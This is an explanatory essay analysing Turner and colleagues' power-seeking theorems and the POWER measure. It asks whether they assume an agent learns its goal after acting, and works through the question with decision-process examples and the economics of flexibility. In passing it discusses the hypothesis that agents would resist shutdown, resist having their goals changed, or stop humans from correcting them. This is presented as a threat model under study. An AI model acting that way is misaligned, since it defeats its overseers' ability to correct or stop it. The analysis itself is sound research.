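# Do power-seeking theorems assume that the goal arrives after the agent acts?

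## Power as average optimal value, and the question of when the goal is known

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about how an agent should act to best achieve its goal when an observer knows its environment but not the goal. They describe environments in which, for most possible goals, the best plan keeps the agent running and keeps many outcomes within its reach. In debates about advanced AI, people cite them as formal support for the worry that capable systems would resist shutdown and gather resources almost regardless of what their designers asked for. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves the best known of these theorems and proposes a formal measure of how much power a situation gives an agent. Whether that measure fits the agents people worry about depends on when the goal is known.

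An agent at a junction can take one of two paths. One leads to permanent shutdown, and the other leads to a region with many possible outcomes that the agent can choose among later. Does the agent already know its goal when it chooses a path?

If the agent knows its goal before it moves, the number of outcomes on the open road is, by itself, of no use to it. It should take whichever road leads to its favourite outcome, and if its goal is best served by being off, that is the road to shutdown. If it has to move first and learns its goal on arrival, the open road is attractive because it gives the agent a better chance of serving whatever goal it turns out to have. Both agents may well take the same road, but for different reasons, so an argument based on the second agent's reason doesn't automatically apply to the first.

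The informal idea behind the theorems is older than the mathematics. Stephen Omohundro wrote in 2008 of "basic drives" that advanced AI systems would tend to share, and Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its standard form, the instrumental convergence thesis. According to the thesis, achieving certain intermediate aims would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His first example is self-preservation. An agent with a final goal about the future can often help achieve it by acting later, so it has a reason now to try to survive until then.

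The agent in Bostrom's argument has its goal from the start, but the person trying to predict the agent doesn't know that goal. Bostrom offers the thesis as a way to foresee what a superintelligence would do without detailed knowledge of its final goals.

### States, goals and optimal value

Turner and colleagues represent situations like the junction as Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment. At each state the agent takes an *action*, which moves it to a next state that may depend partly on chance. In a *terminal state* every action returns the agent to the same state, so it is a natural way to represent shutdown. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

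A *reward function*, $R$, gives each state a number, called its reward, and the agent tries to accumulate as much reward as it can. The reward function is also called the agent's "goal" here. The *discount rate*, $\gamma$, is between 0 and 1, and reward $t$ steps from now has weight $\gamma^t$. If $\gamma = 1/2$, reward one step from now counts half as much as reward now, and reward two steps from now counts a quarter as much. If $\gamma$ is near 1, reward in the distant future counts almost as much as reward now.

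The *optimal value* $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the maximum discounted reward that any policy can collect starting from state $s$ under the reward function $R$. To compute it, one fixes $R$ and finds the policy that does best under it. The definition doesn't include what the agent believes about $R$.

The last ingredient is a *reward distribution*, a probability distribution over reward functions. A probability distribution usually expresses somebody's uncertainty, so it matters whose. Turner and colleagues introduce theirs as "our prior beliefs about the agent's reward function". They have in mind an engineer who may know the environment a system will run in but not the exact form of the reward it will optimise, or a researcher who wants to reason about future agents whose details nobody has settled yet. In both cases the person is unsure of the reward function, but the agent may already know it.

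### The POWER formula

Philosophers have several accounts of power, and Turner and colleagues start from the dispositional one, on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money gives power in this sense because it helps with so many different things. A person in handcuffs has little of it because most projects have become harder. Since optimal value measures how well an agent could do at one goal from a given state, its average over many goals is a plausible measure of how well placed the agent is in general. The authors adjust that average in two ways and call the result POWER:

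$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) \;=\; \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[\,V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\,\big]$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest total reward the agent could get from $s$ if its goal were $R$. That total includes $R(s)$, the reward for the agent's current state. The agent collects this reward whatever it does next, so the formula subtracts it and leaves only future reward. $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over reward functions, weighted by the reward distribution.

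The fraction in front, $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, rescales the sum. A reward of 1 at every step from the next one onward adds up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ after discounting, which grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Multiplying by the fraction turns that sum back into 1. POWER is therefore the average reward per step that the agent would get from the next step on if it pursued each goal as well as possible, with nearer steps weighted more. An action seeks POWER relative to an alternative if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER as the alternative does.

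In the paper's small worked example, each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. At the terminal state, the agent has no choices and receives the same reward forever. That reward is a single draw with mean 1/2, so the terminal state has POWER 1/2 at any discount rate.

Now put the agent in a state where it has two outcomes it can stay in: it can remain where it is, or move to a neighbouring state and remain there. For each goal it will settle in whichever of the two pays more, so from the next step on it receives the larger of two draws. The larger of two uniform draws falls below $x$ only if both do, which happens with probability $x^2$, and a quantity distributed that way averages 2/3. In full, the average optimal value is

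$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{2}{3}$$

where the 1/2 is the average reward for the state the agent starts in. Take that away, multiply by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, and 2/3 is what remains.

Another state in the example shows that POWER depends on more than the number of states an agent can reach. From this state, the agent can stay put or visit a neighbour, but it must return from the neighbour on the next step. If the neighbour has the higher reward, the agent can collect that reward only every other step. POWER here is $\left(\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma\right)/(1+\gamma)$, which falls from 2/3 towards 7/12 as the agent cares more about the future. The agent can reach two states in both cases, but here it has less control over where it ends up.

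All of these numbers are for the uniform distribution. If the distribution instead puts all its weight on the reward function that gives a reward of 1 at the terminal state and 0 everywhere else, the terminal state has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues point out that a state has POWER only relative to a distribution over goals.

### Where the average stands

The 2/3 depends on maximizing before averaging. The calculation first finds the optimal value for each goal, which is the value of the best policy for that goal from $s$ onward, and then averages these values over goals.

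Reversing the order gives a lower number. Suppose the agent had to follow one plan whatever its goal was. Staying put and moving to the neighbour would each average 1/2, no plan would do better, and the advantage over the terminal state would disappear. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner calls the difference between the two averages the "value of reward information" and proves that it is never negative. In the example, it is 1/6 of a unit of reward per step, which only an agent that can fit its plan to its goal can gain.

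So the agent must have its goal by the time it chooses how to leave $s$, but the formula doesn't specify when it got the goal. For example, a thousand agents could stand at $s$, each with a goal it has always had, while an observer averages how well they do. Or a single agent could arrive at $s$ without a goal, open an envelope that contains one, and act on it. That agent's expected value before it opens the envelope is again 2/3.

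The stories differ one step earlier, at the junction. The agent whose envelope is still sealed has good reason to compare 1/2 with 2/3 and head for the state with two outcomes. The thousand agents don't need either figure, because each can look up the reward its own goal assigns to each place. Those whose goal assigns the most reward to the terminal state will go there, despite its low POWER.

### The charge and the denial

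A critic could use this to challenge the whole approach, arguing that POWER is what an agent would maximise if it had to act before learning its goal. A trained agent is usually thought to have its goal, whatever it is, before it acts. If the power-seeking theorems get their result by averaging over goals in this way, they implicitly assume that the goal arrives after the agent acts, and they describe an agent nobody is planning to build.

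The charge has some basis in other work by Turner, the lead author of the power-seeking theorems, which describes a precise setting where POWER measures the value of being well placed before the goal is known. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) studies an assistant that must act for a while before a human tells it the true objective. One example is an Uber driver with no passenger yet, who moves to a spot from which many likely trips would be quick to start. The paper proves that such an assistant should trade off the reward it expects on average while it waits against its POWER when it learns the objective. If all states give the same reward on average, only POWER is left to maximise.

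Some later writing treats the uncertainty as the agent's own. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which argues that a theorem in this family fails to support a claim about catastrophic pursuit of goals, restates POWER with the distribution as the agent's credences, its degrees of belief about which reward function applies. Taken literally, this describes an agent unsure of its own goal. But the formula still averages the value of the best policy for each reward function separately, and an unsure agent can follow that policy only if it learns which reward function applies before it has to choose. Read this way, the formula requires the goal to arrive late, or something very like that.

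Turner and colleagues deny that their results require uncertainty about the agent's reward function. After describing cases in which an observer is unsure of that function, they write that their results "do not hinge on such uncertainty", because the results also hold for degenerate distributions, which put all their weight on a single reward function. They repeat the point after their main theorems, which they say apply to individual reward functions as well as to distributions over them.

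The denial in that passage is about the observer's uncertainty, while the charge is about the agent's. Still, if only one goal is possible, the agent has nothing to learn about it later, so a result that holds in that case can't depend on the goal arriving late. This is a serious reply, but it has a limitation when the result is about POWER itself. With only one goal in the distribution, POWER is just a rescaled optimal value for that goal, and it no longer reflects the "range of goals" that made it a measure of power. This is how the terminal state discussed above could rank highest. To get a general result, the paper compares each goal, or each distribution, with the versions of it that swap which states get which rewards, and makes claims about most of those versions.

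Some of these claims are about which states have more POWER, and others are about which actions are optimal. An appendix to the paper describes an environment where the action that seeks more POWER is the one less likely to be optimal, so a defence of one kind of claim may not support the other.

To find where the charge holds, one has to check the timing of the goal in the model, the theorem, the agent and the argument. The model may let the agent's policy depend on the goal from the first action, or only from some later step. The theorem may compare averages over goals, or may state what is optimal for each goal. Whether a trained system has a goal when it acts, and how long it has had it, is an empirical question. The argument can fail even when the theorem and the description of the agent are both correct, because it may apply a theorem that assumes one timing to an agent with another.

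## Comparing an agent that knows its goal with one that learns it later

Some formulas about goals and values maximise over an agent's choices and average over reward functions, where the averaging represents somebody's ignorance of the goal. The order of these two operations shows when the agent learns its goal. If the maximum is inside the average, the agent can choose differently for each reward function, so it must know its goal by the time it chooses. If the maximum is outside, the agent makes a single choice for all the reward functions, without knowing which one applies.

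Suppose an agent makes a first move $a$, then follows a plan $\sigma$, and earns total reward $V_R(a,\sigma)$ under the reward function $R$. We can average over reward functions in three places.

Under an *early draw*, the goal is fixed and the agent knows it before its first action. It can fit both the first move and the later plan to that goal:

$$\text{Early} \;=\; \mathbb{E}_R\Big[\max_{a}\,\max_{\sigma}\, V_R(a,\sigma)\Big]$$

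Under a *late draw*, the agent acts first, then learns its goal, then goes on acting with that knowledge. Only the later plan can depend on the goal:

$$\text{Late} \;=\; \max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_R\Big[\max_{\sigma}\, V_R(a,\sigma)\Big]$$

With *no reveal*, the agent never learns which goal applies and has to act on its average expectation throughout:

$$\text{None} \;=\; \max_{a}\,\max_{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R(a,\sigma)\big]$$

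An agent that never learns its goal behaves just like an agent whose goal has always been the average of the candidate reward functions. Total reward is a sum, so a fixed plan's average value over many reward functions equals its value under the average reward function.

In the late-draw and no-reveal formulas the agent itself does the averaging when it chooses. In the early-draw formula only an observer does.

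### A fork with three outcomes

A small invented example is enough to separate the three cases. An agent at a fork can go left to outcome A, or right to a second choice between B and C. Its goal assigns each outcome a value, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. There are no other rewards and no discounting. The figures for this example are direct calculations, not results from the literature.

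An early-draw agent knows all three values at the start and heads for the largest, which averages 3/4 for three uniform draws. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so going right is best for two-thirds of goals and going left is best for the other third.

A late-draw agent has to choose a direction before it knows any of the values. Going left has an expected value of 1/2. If it goes right, it will learn its goal in time to pick the better of B and C, and the larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3. Every late-draw agent therefore goes right, because they all have the same information before the reveal. A third of them will then learn that A was their best outcome, which they can no longer reach.

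With no reveal, all three outcomes are worth 1/2 and the agent is indifferent.

The number 2/3 has been used above in two different senses. For early-draw agents, it is the share of reward functions, weighted by the distribution, for which going right is optimal. Turner and colleagues would call this the *optimality probability* of going right. For late-draw agents, it is an amount of reward.

The share of goals that favour going right equals the late-draw value of going right because the values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the better of B and C is worth $m$, A is worth less than $m$ with probability $m$. Averaging $m$ over its possible values therefore gives both quantities.

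With other distributions, the two numbers differ. If the values run from 0 to 10, the late-draw value is about 6.7 and the share is still 2/3. If each value is the square of a uniform draw, so most outcomes are worth little, the late-draw value of going right falls to 1/2, while the share is still 2/3 by symmetry. The share stays the same because it depends only on how goals rank the outcomes, whereas the late-draw value also depends on how large the values are.

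### Why learning the goal sooner never hurts

In the fork the three values come out as 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, and the order is the same in every environment.

To see why early is at least as large as late, pick any first move. For a given reward function, an agent that can choose its first move to suit that reward function does at least as well as one stuck with the move just picked, if both follow the best plan afterwards. This holds for each reward function separately, so it also holds on average. And it holds whichever first move one picked, including the one that is best on average, so

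$$\mathbb{E}_R\Big[\max_{a}\max_{\sigma} V_R(a,\sigma)\Big] \;\geq\; \max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_R\Big[\max_{\sigma} V_R(a,\sigma)\Big].$$

The same step works for the later plan. Fix a first move and a plan. An agent that chooses its plan after seeing the reward function does at least as well, for each reward function, as one that follows the fixed plan. Averaging, and then taking the best fixed plan and the best first move, gives

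$$\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_R\Big[\max_{\sigma} V_R(a,\sigma)\Big] \;\geq\; \max_{a}\max_{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R(a,\sigma)\big].$$

The gap between early and late is how much an agent gains by learning its goal before the first move instead of just after it. In the fork, this gap is 1/12. A third of late-draw agents turn out to want A most, but they have already gone right, so they get their second-best outcome, which is worth 1/4 less on average, while the other two-thirds lose nothing.

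The gap between late and no reveal is 1/6, which is the value of learning the goal before the second choice instead of never. An agent that has gone right and must choose between B and C without knowing the goal picks the worse one half the time, and loses 1/3 on average when it does.

The gaps add up to 1/4, which is Turner's "value of reward information" for the fork. He compares only two cases, an early draw and no reveal. He leaves open the question of when this value is small, which the argument above partly answers. The value is zero when one plan is best for practically every goal, and small when goals with different best plans can share one plan with little loss.

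Decision theorists call the general principle Good's theorem, after a 1967 paper by I. J. Good. It states that a coherent agent always prefers to collect free evidence before deciding rather than ignore it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea further back, to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and an article that Hosiasson published in 1931. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains that an agent can always act as if it hadn't received a piece of information, so free information never removes any of the agent's options and may add some.

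Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that the theorem "may be false" as a universal rule, and that the sound advice behind it is to make one's act depend on the answer to a question. They think looking first is rational only when it lets one do that. Their doubts don't affect the ordering above, which follows from the definitions of the three values. In the fork, the agent learns its goal exactly and without penalty, and learning it doesn't change the rewards. Their advice also fits the fork, where the whole gain of 1/6 comes from letting the choice between B and C depend on the goal. An agent that planned to take B regardless would gain nothing from learning its goal.

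The ordering assumes that the agent already cares, at its first move, about the goal it will learn later. This is a substantial assumption, and it separates learning a goal from having one's goal changed. In the side-effects paper by Turner and colleagues, the human knows the assistant's true objective from the start and reveals it later. The assistant's task throughout is to serve that objective, whatever it turns out to be.

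An agent that has a goal and expects somebody to replace that goal next week is in an early draw. It has no reason to keep options open for the new goal, and it may have good reason to prevent the change. Tarsney gives the standard illustration of an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible and may be changed into one that wants as few as possible. The change would probably lead to fewer paperclips, so the agent should resist it, judged by its present goal. Turner and colleagues see the same danger in practice: an agent that shares an environment with people may stop them from correcting it so that it can keep pursuing its present objective. A goal that "arrives later" is therefore a late draw only if the agent's present choices already defer to it.

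### When the first move of one kind suits every goal

Early and late draws give the same value when a single first move is best for practically every goal. The fork has no such move, because going right gives up A. If the right-hand road also led to A, the later choice would be among all three outcomes. Going right would then be at least as good as going left for every goal, and both early-draw and late-draw agents could expect a value of 3/4.

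Tarsney studies agents with fixed goals in situations of this sort. His agents maximise expected utility, know their utility functions, and are certain that those functions won't change, so they are all early-draw agents. He represents each position in a decision tree by the set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) that the agent can still bring about from there. In his simplest sense, one position gives more power than another if its set contains every lottery in the other's set and at least one more.

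An agent with a randomly generated goal is then more likely than not to choose the larger set, because that set is never worse and is better for some goals. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent can always shift a little more probability towards an outcome it likes, so every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will choose the larger set.

None of this assumes that the goal is drawn after the agent acts. An agent with a definite goal can still want more power, as long as that power gives it an option that serves the goal better. When the larger set of options extends the smaller one in every direction, any agent with a non-trivial goal will accept some sufficiently small risk of a bad outcome to get the larger set.

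### Charging a toll

So a willingness to pay for options doesn't by itself separate the two timings. How much an agent pays, and for which options, does.

Suppose taking the right-hand road of the original fork subtracts a penalty $c$ from the value the agent gets. For a late-draw agent, right is now worth $2/3 - c$ and left is still worth 1/2, so all late-draw agents go right if $c$ is below 1/6 and none do if it is above.

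An early-draw agent goes right if the better of B and C beats A by more than the toll. The larger of two uniform draws has density $2m$ at the value $m$, and A falls below $m - c$ with probability $m - c$ as long as $m$ is at least $c$. The share of goals for which going right is best is therefore

$$\int_c^1 (m-c)\,2m\;dm \;=\; \frac{2}{3} - c + \frac{c^3}{3}.$$

| Toll for going right | Early draw: share going right | Late draw | No reveal |
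|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | All go right | Indifferent |
| 0.1 | 57% | All go right | All go left |
| 1/6 | 50% | Indifferent | All go left |
| 0.3 | 38% | All go left | All go left |
| 0.5 | 21% | All go left | All go left |

As the toll rises, early-draw agents stop going right gradually, while late-draw agents all stop at the same toll. At a toll of 0.3, early-draw agents still go right for 38% of goals, but no late-draw agent does. Under those goals, B or C is worth far more than A, and an early-draw agent knows this when it decides whether to accept the toll.

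The early share falls below one half at almost the same toll at which late-draw agents stop going right. An early-draw agent goes right if the toll is less than the value of its better right-hand outcome minus the value of A, a difference that is negative for agents that prefer A. The late-draw agent's limit of 1/6 is the mean of that difference over all goals, whereas the early share falls below one half at the median, about 0.168. The mean and median nearly agree in this fork, but they may not under a more lopsided distribution. If going right were enormously better under a few goals and going left were slightly better under most, a late-draw agent would go right and most early-draw agents would go left.

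Adding A to the right-hand road widens the difference between the two timings. A late-draw agent choosing later among three outcomes expects 3/4, so the highest toll it will pay rises from 1/6 to 1/4. It will pay up to 1/12 more to keep A available because it doesn't yet know which outcome it will prefer. The early-draw shares in the table stay the same for every toll above zero, because those agents already know which outcome they want. An agent that prefers A can reach it for free on the left, and one that prefers B or C has no use for A.

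There are also cases between a late draw and no reveal. Suppose the agent learns its goal before the second choice only with probability $q$, and otherwise has to choose between B and C blindly. Going right is then worth

$$q\cdot\frac{2}{3} + (1-q)\cdot\frac{1}{2} \;=\; \frac{1}{2} + \frac{q}{6},$$

and the agent pays a toll of up to $q/6$. If the toll is 0.1, it goes right only if it thinks the chance of learning its goal in time is better than 60%. What an agent of this kind will pay for flexibility thus depends directly on how likely it thinks it is to learn something it can use.

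### How POWER fits a late draw

To see how POWER relates to a late draw, undo the two adjustments that separate it from average optimal value. Multiplying the definition by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ and adding back the expected reward of the current state gives

$$\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[R(s)\big] + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\text{POWER}(s,\gamma).$$

Turner and colleagues use this identity to prove their main theorem. The left-hand side is what an agent can expect if it learns its goal on arriving at $s$ and then acts on it. The left-hand side is also the inner part of the late-draw formula.

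Now give an agent in state $s_0$ one move before the reveal. If the move leads to state $s'$, the agent's expected total is

$$\mathbb{E}_R\big[R(s_0)\big] + \gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_R\big[R(s')\big] + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\text{POWER}(s',\gamma)\right),$$

with a further average over $s'$ if the result of the move depends on chance. The reward at $s_0$ is the same whatever the agent does. If every state also has the same expected reward, the reward at $s'$ makes no difference to the choice either. Only POWER is left, multiplied by a positive constant. Under that condition a late-draw agent with one move to make goes wherever its expected POWER is highest, exactly as the critic's charge has it.

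The fork can also be written as a decision process. A, B and C are states in which the agent stays forever, the right-hand junction is also a state, and each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution. State A then has POWER 1/2 and the junction has POWER 2/3, the same two values that the late-draw agent compared.

A late-draw agent doesn't always maximise POWER, though, because the condition about equal expected rewards can fail, as it does with the toll. A charge at the junction lowers the junction's expected reward but not its POWER, which leaves out the current state's reward. A late-draw agent that finds the toll too high goes left, to the state with less POWER. The agent does maximise POWER when its choice makes no difference to the reward it expects in the meantime, or in the limit where $\gamma$ approaches 1 and any single payment becomes negligible compared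 with the rewards of an endless future.

When the agent makes more than one move before the reveal, timing matters again. Turner and colleagues let the reveal come at a random step $t$ that the agent's behaviour can't influence. If expected rewards are equal across states, the agent maximises the expected value of $\gamma^{t+1}\,\text{POWER}(s_t,\gamma)$, which is its POWER at the moment of the reveal, discounted for the wait. Its POWER at other times doesn't count. For example, a driver who knows that the next request will come at noon can spend the morning in a dead end, as long as she is somewhere central by noon.

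The same model includes the extreme cases in which the agent learns its goal before acting or never learns it. If the agent is certain to learn its goal at step zero, it never uses its plan for acting without knowing the goal, so all such plans are equally good. If the expected wait grows without limit, the best the agent can do is maximise the average reward function, as it would if it never learned its goal.

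A special case of the model has an awkward consequence for anyone who hopes to infer the timing from behaviour. Suppose the agent has the same chance $p$ of learning its goal at every step. Turner and colleagues prove that its best behaviour before the reveal is then whatever is optimal for the reward function

$$R'(s) \;=\; (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[R(s)\big] + p\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)\big],$$

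discounted at the rate $(1-p)\gamma$. At each state the agent either fails to learn its goal and collects the average reward, or learns it and collects the average optimal value from there on. But $R'$ is an ordinary function from states to numbers. An agent that had always had $R'$ as its settled goal, at that discount rate, would act in the same way. Before the reveal, then, nothing in the late-draw agent's behaviour rules out a fixed goal that happens to reward having many options.

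The experiments in the same paper involve an agent of this kind. Turner and colleagues compared two agents in small grid worlds. One tried to reach a goal square. The other had the same task plus a penalty for any change in how well it could do at 20 randomly generated side tasks, a method called attainable utility preservation. To score both agents, they assumed that a new objective was revealed at step 10 and that each agent pursued it optimally from then on.

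In a world where a careless agent irreversibly pushes a crate into a corner, the penalised agent scored higher on 780 of 1,000 random objectives. In another world, where the hazard was bumping into a pacing human, it scored higher on only 493, and the paper does not explain the difference. The first result is what the theory of late draws would suggest, while the second is close to chance. In both worlds, the penalised agent knew its reward function, including the penalty, and did not wait to learn its goal. Part of that reward function gave it an incentive to protect its ability to do other things.

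### Flexibility in economics

Economists arrived at the late-draw formula decades earlier, while asking why people like to keep their options open. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices between sets of options from which a person will later pick one item. For example, a person may choose a restaurant now and a meal later. Someone has a preference for flexibility if they find every set at least as good as any smaller set it contains.

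That much is true of anyone who can ignore options they don't want. Kreps also allowed people to strictly prefer a combined set to either of its parts. A diner might rank a restaurant that serves fish and meat above one that serves only fish and also above one that serves only meat. If the diner already knew that she wanted fish, the fish restaurant would be just as good as the one with both. Kreps proved that choices of this sort are "as if" the person is "uncertain about future tastes". The value of a set $M$ takes the form

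$$W(M) \;=\; \sum_{k}\,\max_{x \in M} u_k(x),$$

where each $k$ is a taste the person might turn out to have, and $u_k$ is the value that taste assigns to each item. The probabilities of the tastes are folded into the $u_k$. The maximum is inside the sum, so the person picks the item after learning her taste. The choice of $M$ is outside it, so she picks the restaurant before. That is a late draw, with a sum in place of an average.

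Kreps's property distinguishes the two timings more sharply than any average can. At the right-hand junction of the fork, a late-draw agent values the set containing only B at 1/2, the set containing only C at 1/2, and the set containing both at 2/3, so it strictly prefers the combined set to each part. No early-draw agent does, because the option its goal ranks higher is as good alone as the combined set. Averaging over many early-draw agents also gives 1/2, 1/2 and 2/3, so the averages match a preference for flexibility that none of the individual agents has.

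The words "as if" limit what one can conclude from such choices. Kreps's model also leaves open which future tastes to attribute to a person, because different sets of tastes can explain the same choices. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends the model to a richer range of options and finds that the set of possible future tastes is then essentially unique. It also allows for people who sometimes prefer commitment, such as a dieter who would rather eat at a restaurant that serves no dessert. None of the three timings can produce that preference, because adding an option never lowers a maximum.

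A bigger limitation is that uncertainty about the world can lead to the same behaviour as uncertainty about one's goal. Suppose an agent only ever wants money. If it goes left, it must take a single box without looking inside. If it goes right, it can look inside two boxes before taking one. If each box holds a uniform random amount between 0 and 1, going right is worth 2/3 and going left is worth 1/2, so the agent will pay up to 1/6 to go right. These figures are the same as in the late-draw case, even though the agent knew its goal throughout. The order of maximum and average shows when an agent learns something, but to conclude that it learns its goal, one has to check that the average is over goals rather than facts.

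The economics of irreversible decisions mostly concerns facts in this sense. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) consider irreversible decisions, such as developing a wild area, when the future benefits of leaving it alone are uncertain. If the decision is all or nothing and people can expect to learn more about those benefits, waiting has extra value, which Arrow and Fisher called "quasi-option value". This value can justify delay even when delay has a cost.

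For example, suppose damming a valley is worth 0.6 and preserving it is worth a uniform random amount between 0 and 1, which the planner will learn next year. A planner who replaces the unknown amount with its average compares 0.6 with 0.5 and builds the dam now. A planner who waits will build the dam if preservation turns out to be worth less than 0.6, which has probability 0.6. Otherwise she will keep the valley, which is then worth 0.8 on average. Waiting is therefore worth $0.6\cdot 0.6 + 0.4\cdot 0.8 = 0.68$, so the planner should be willing to lose up to 0.08 by delaying. This 0.08 is the difference in value between a late reveal and no reveal, the same kind of quantity as the 1/6 in the fork.

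It is less clear whether the prospect of learning makes people more cautious about irreversible acts in general. The early results covered all-or-nothing decisions, like the choice between left and right at the fork, and decisions whose benefits rise in proportion to the amount developed. The effect can disappear when someone can choose how much to develop and the benefits are not proportional to that amount. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, including whenever information becomes more valuable as the decision-maker's flexibility increases. It also concludes that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

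## Checking when each power-seeking theorem fixes the goal

Applying this test to a power-seeking theorem requires finding out what the theorem varies, when that is fixed, and whether the agent or only an observer is uncertain about it. The best-known result in the field makes two claims, which need to be checked separately because the test has a different outcome for each.

Proposition 6.9 of Turner and colleagues compares two actions available to an agent in the same state, one of which offers at least as many options as the other. The first half is that, for most reward distributions, the action with more options leads to at least as much POWER. The second half is that, for most reward distributions, that action is optimal at least as often. Both halves depend on precise definitions of "at least as many options" and "most".

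### Copies of a set of options

Suppose an agent can go left into a corridor that leads only to outcome A, or right into a corridor that ends in a choice between B and C. It stays forever in whichever outcome it reaches. This is the earlier fork with a corridor added on the left, so that A and B are equally far away.

Turner and colleagues describe each plan by its *visit distribution*, a record of how much discounted time the agent will spend in each state. Going left allows one record, with a step in the left corridor and then A forever. Going right allows two, one ending in B and one in C. Swapping the labels of the two corridors, and A with B, turns the left-hand record into the right-hand record that ends in B. The right-hand branch therefore contains a *copy* of the left-hand branch and also has C.

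This condition is demanding because, without the added corridor, the agent would reach A one step sooner than B, and swapping labels would not make the two records match. The POWER half also requires that the agent be unable to return to its starting point after taking the action with fewer options, and the optimality half requires that there be no third way into either branch. The example meets both side conditions.

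### "Most" as a count over permutations

Neither half could hold for every goal, since an agent that wants only A should go left. Turner and colleagues therefore make their claims about most versions of a goal. A permutation of a reward function reassigns the same rewards among the states, and the *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all its permutations. A distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, whose members come from applying each permutation to every reward function in the distribution. An inequality holds for "most" if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly satisfy it as strictly satisfy the reverse.

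Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 at A and 0 at B and C. Moving the 1 among the three outcomes produces three goals. The goal that rewards A favours going left, and the other two favour going right, into the larger branch. If the 1 can also move to the starting state or either corridor, the orbit has six goals. A reward at the start doesn't affect the choice, and a reward in a corridor favours that corridor, so three goals favour going right, two favour going left, and one favours neither.

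No agent in this count is ever unsure of its goal, and none averages anything over goals to decide where to go.

The proof of the optimality half works the same way. If a reward function makes left strictly better, applying the swap that turned the left-hand branch into part of the right-hand one produces a reward function that makes right strictly better. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so each one that favours left has its own partner that favours right. At least as many reward functions therefore favour right as favour left. The pairing doesn't work in reverse. For example, a reward function that rewards only C favours right both before and after the swap, because the swap leaves C unchanged.

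The count gives every permutation the same weight. Turner and colleagues say in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others, and later that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. So getting from "most permutations" to "probably" requires a further assumption about how likely various goals are. That assumption is unrelated to when an agent learns its goal.

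### A single known goal

If the observer knows exactly which goal the agent has, the reward distribution puts all its probability on that goal, and an action's optimality probability is either 1 or 0. Each distribution in the orbit likewise puts all its probability on one permutation of the goal. A claim about most distributions in the orbit is therefore a claim about most permutations of one goal, as in the two-to-one count above. This is why Turner and colleagues can say that their results hold for individual reward functions.

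An agent known to want only A will go left. The theorem adds that most permutations of this goal, which the agent doesn't have, would have led it to go right. The theorem's wording is easy to misread as a prediction that this agent will go right.

Turner's earlier versions of the theorems assumed that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. They showed that, in a range of environments, an observer who is as uncertain as possible about the agent's objective should think that power-seeking is probably optimal. Turner looked on and off for half a year for a way to drop the assumption, and found one using permutations. The 2021 results are about most objectives, or more generally most beliefs that an observer could have about the objective.

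The older claim is a special case of the claim about orbits. If each state's reward comes independently from the same distribution, swapping states doesn't change the joint distribution of rewards. The joint distribution is then the only member of its orbit, so anything true of most of the orbit is true of that distribution.

Even in the older form, the theorem described what was optimal for an agent that already had its goal, and only the observer was uncertain about what that goal was.

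### What the POWER half claims

The POWER half compares the states that the two actions lead to. The formula requires the agent to know its goal by the time it reaches one of those states, but the claim implies nothing about what the agent knew when it chose between left and right.

It also doesn't predict that any agent will go right. An early-draw agent whose favourite outcome is C seeks POWER, as the paper defines it, just by walking towards C.

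So the mathematics in the POWER half doesn't assume that the goal is drawn after the agent acts. Using that mathematics to explain the agent's choice does, for example by arguing that the agent goes right because POWER is higher there. An agent could have that reason if its goal had yet to be drawn, but it has no use for it once it has a goal.

### Shutdown and long-run reward

Proposition 6.9 holds at every discount rate, but few environments have the exact symmetry it requires. Theorem 6.13 applies to more environments because it covers only agents that maximise average reward per step over an endless future. That average depends only on the share of time that the agent's policy spends in each state in the long run, which is called a *recurrent state distribution*.

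Suppose the agent can reach two sets of these long-run patterns, and the larger contains a copy of the smaller. Suppose also that the patterns in the two sets share no states with any other pattern that could be best for some goal. Then, for most permutations of any goal, ending up in the larger set is optimal at least as often as ending up in the smaller one. The original fork now qualifies without the extra corridor, because it no longer matters that B is one step further away than A.

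Theorem 6.13 fixes the goal before the agent acts. The theorem is about average-optimal agents, and average reward is an average over time under one reward function, not an average over reward functions like POWER. An average-optimal agent therefore knows its goal and is very patient.

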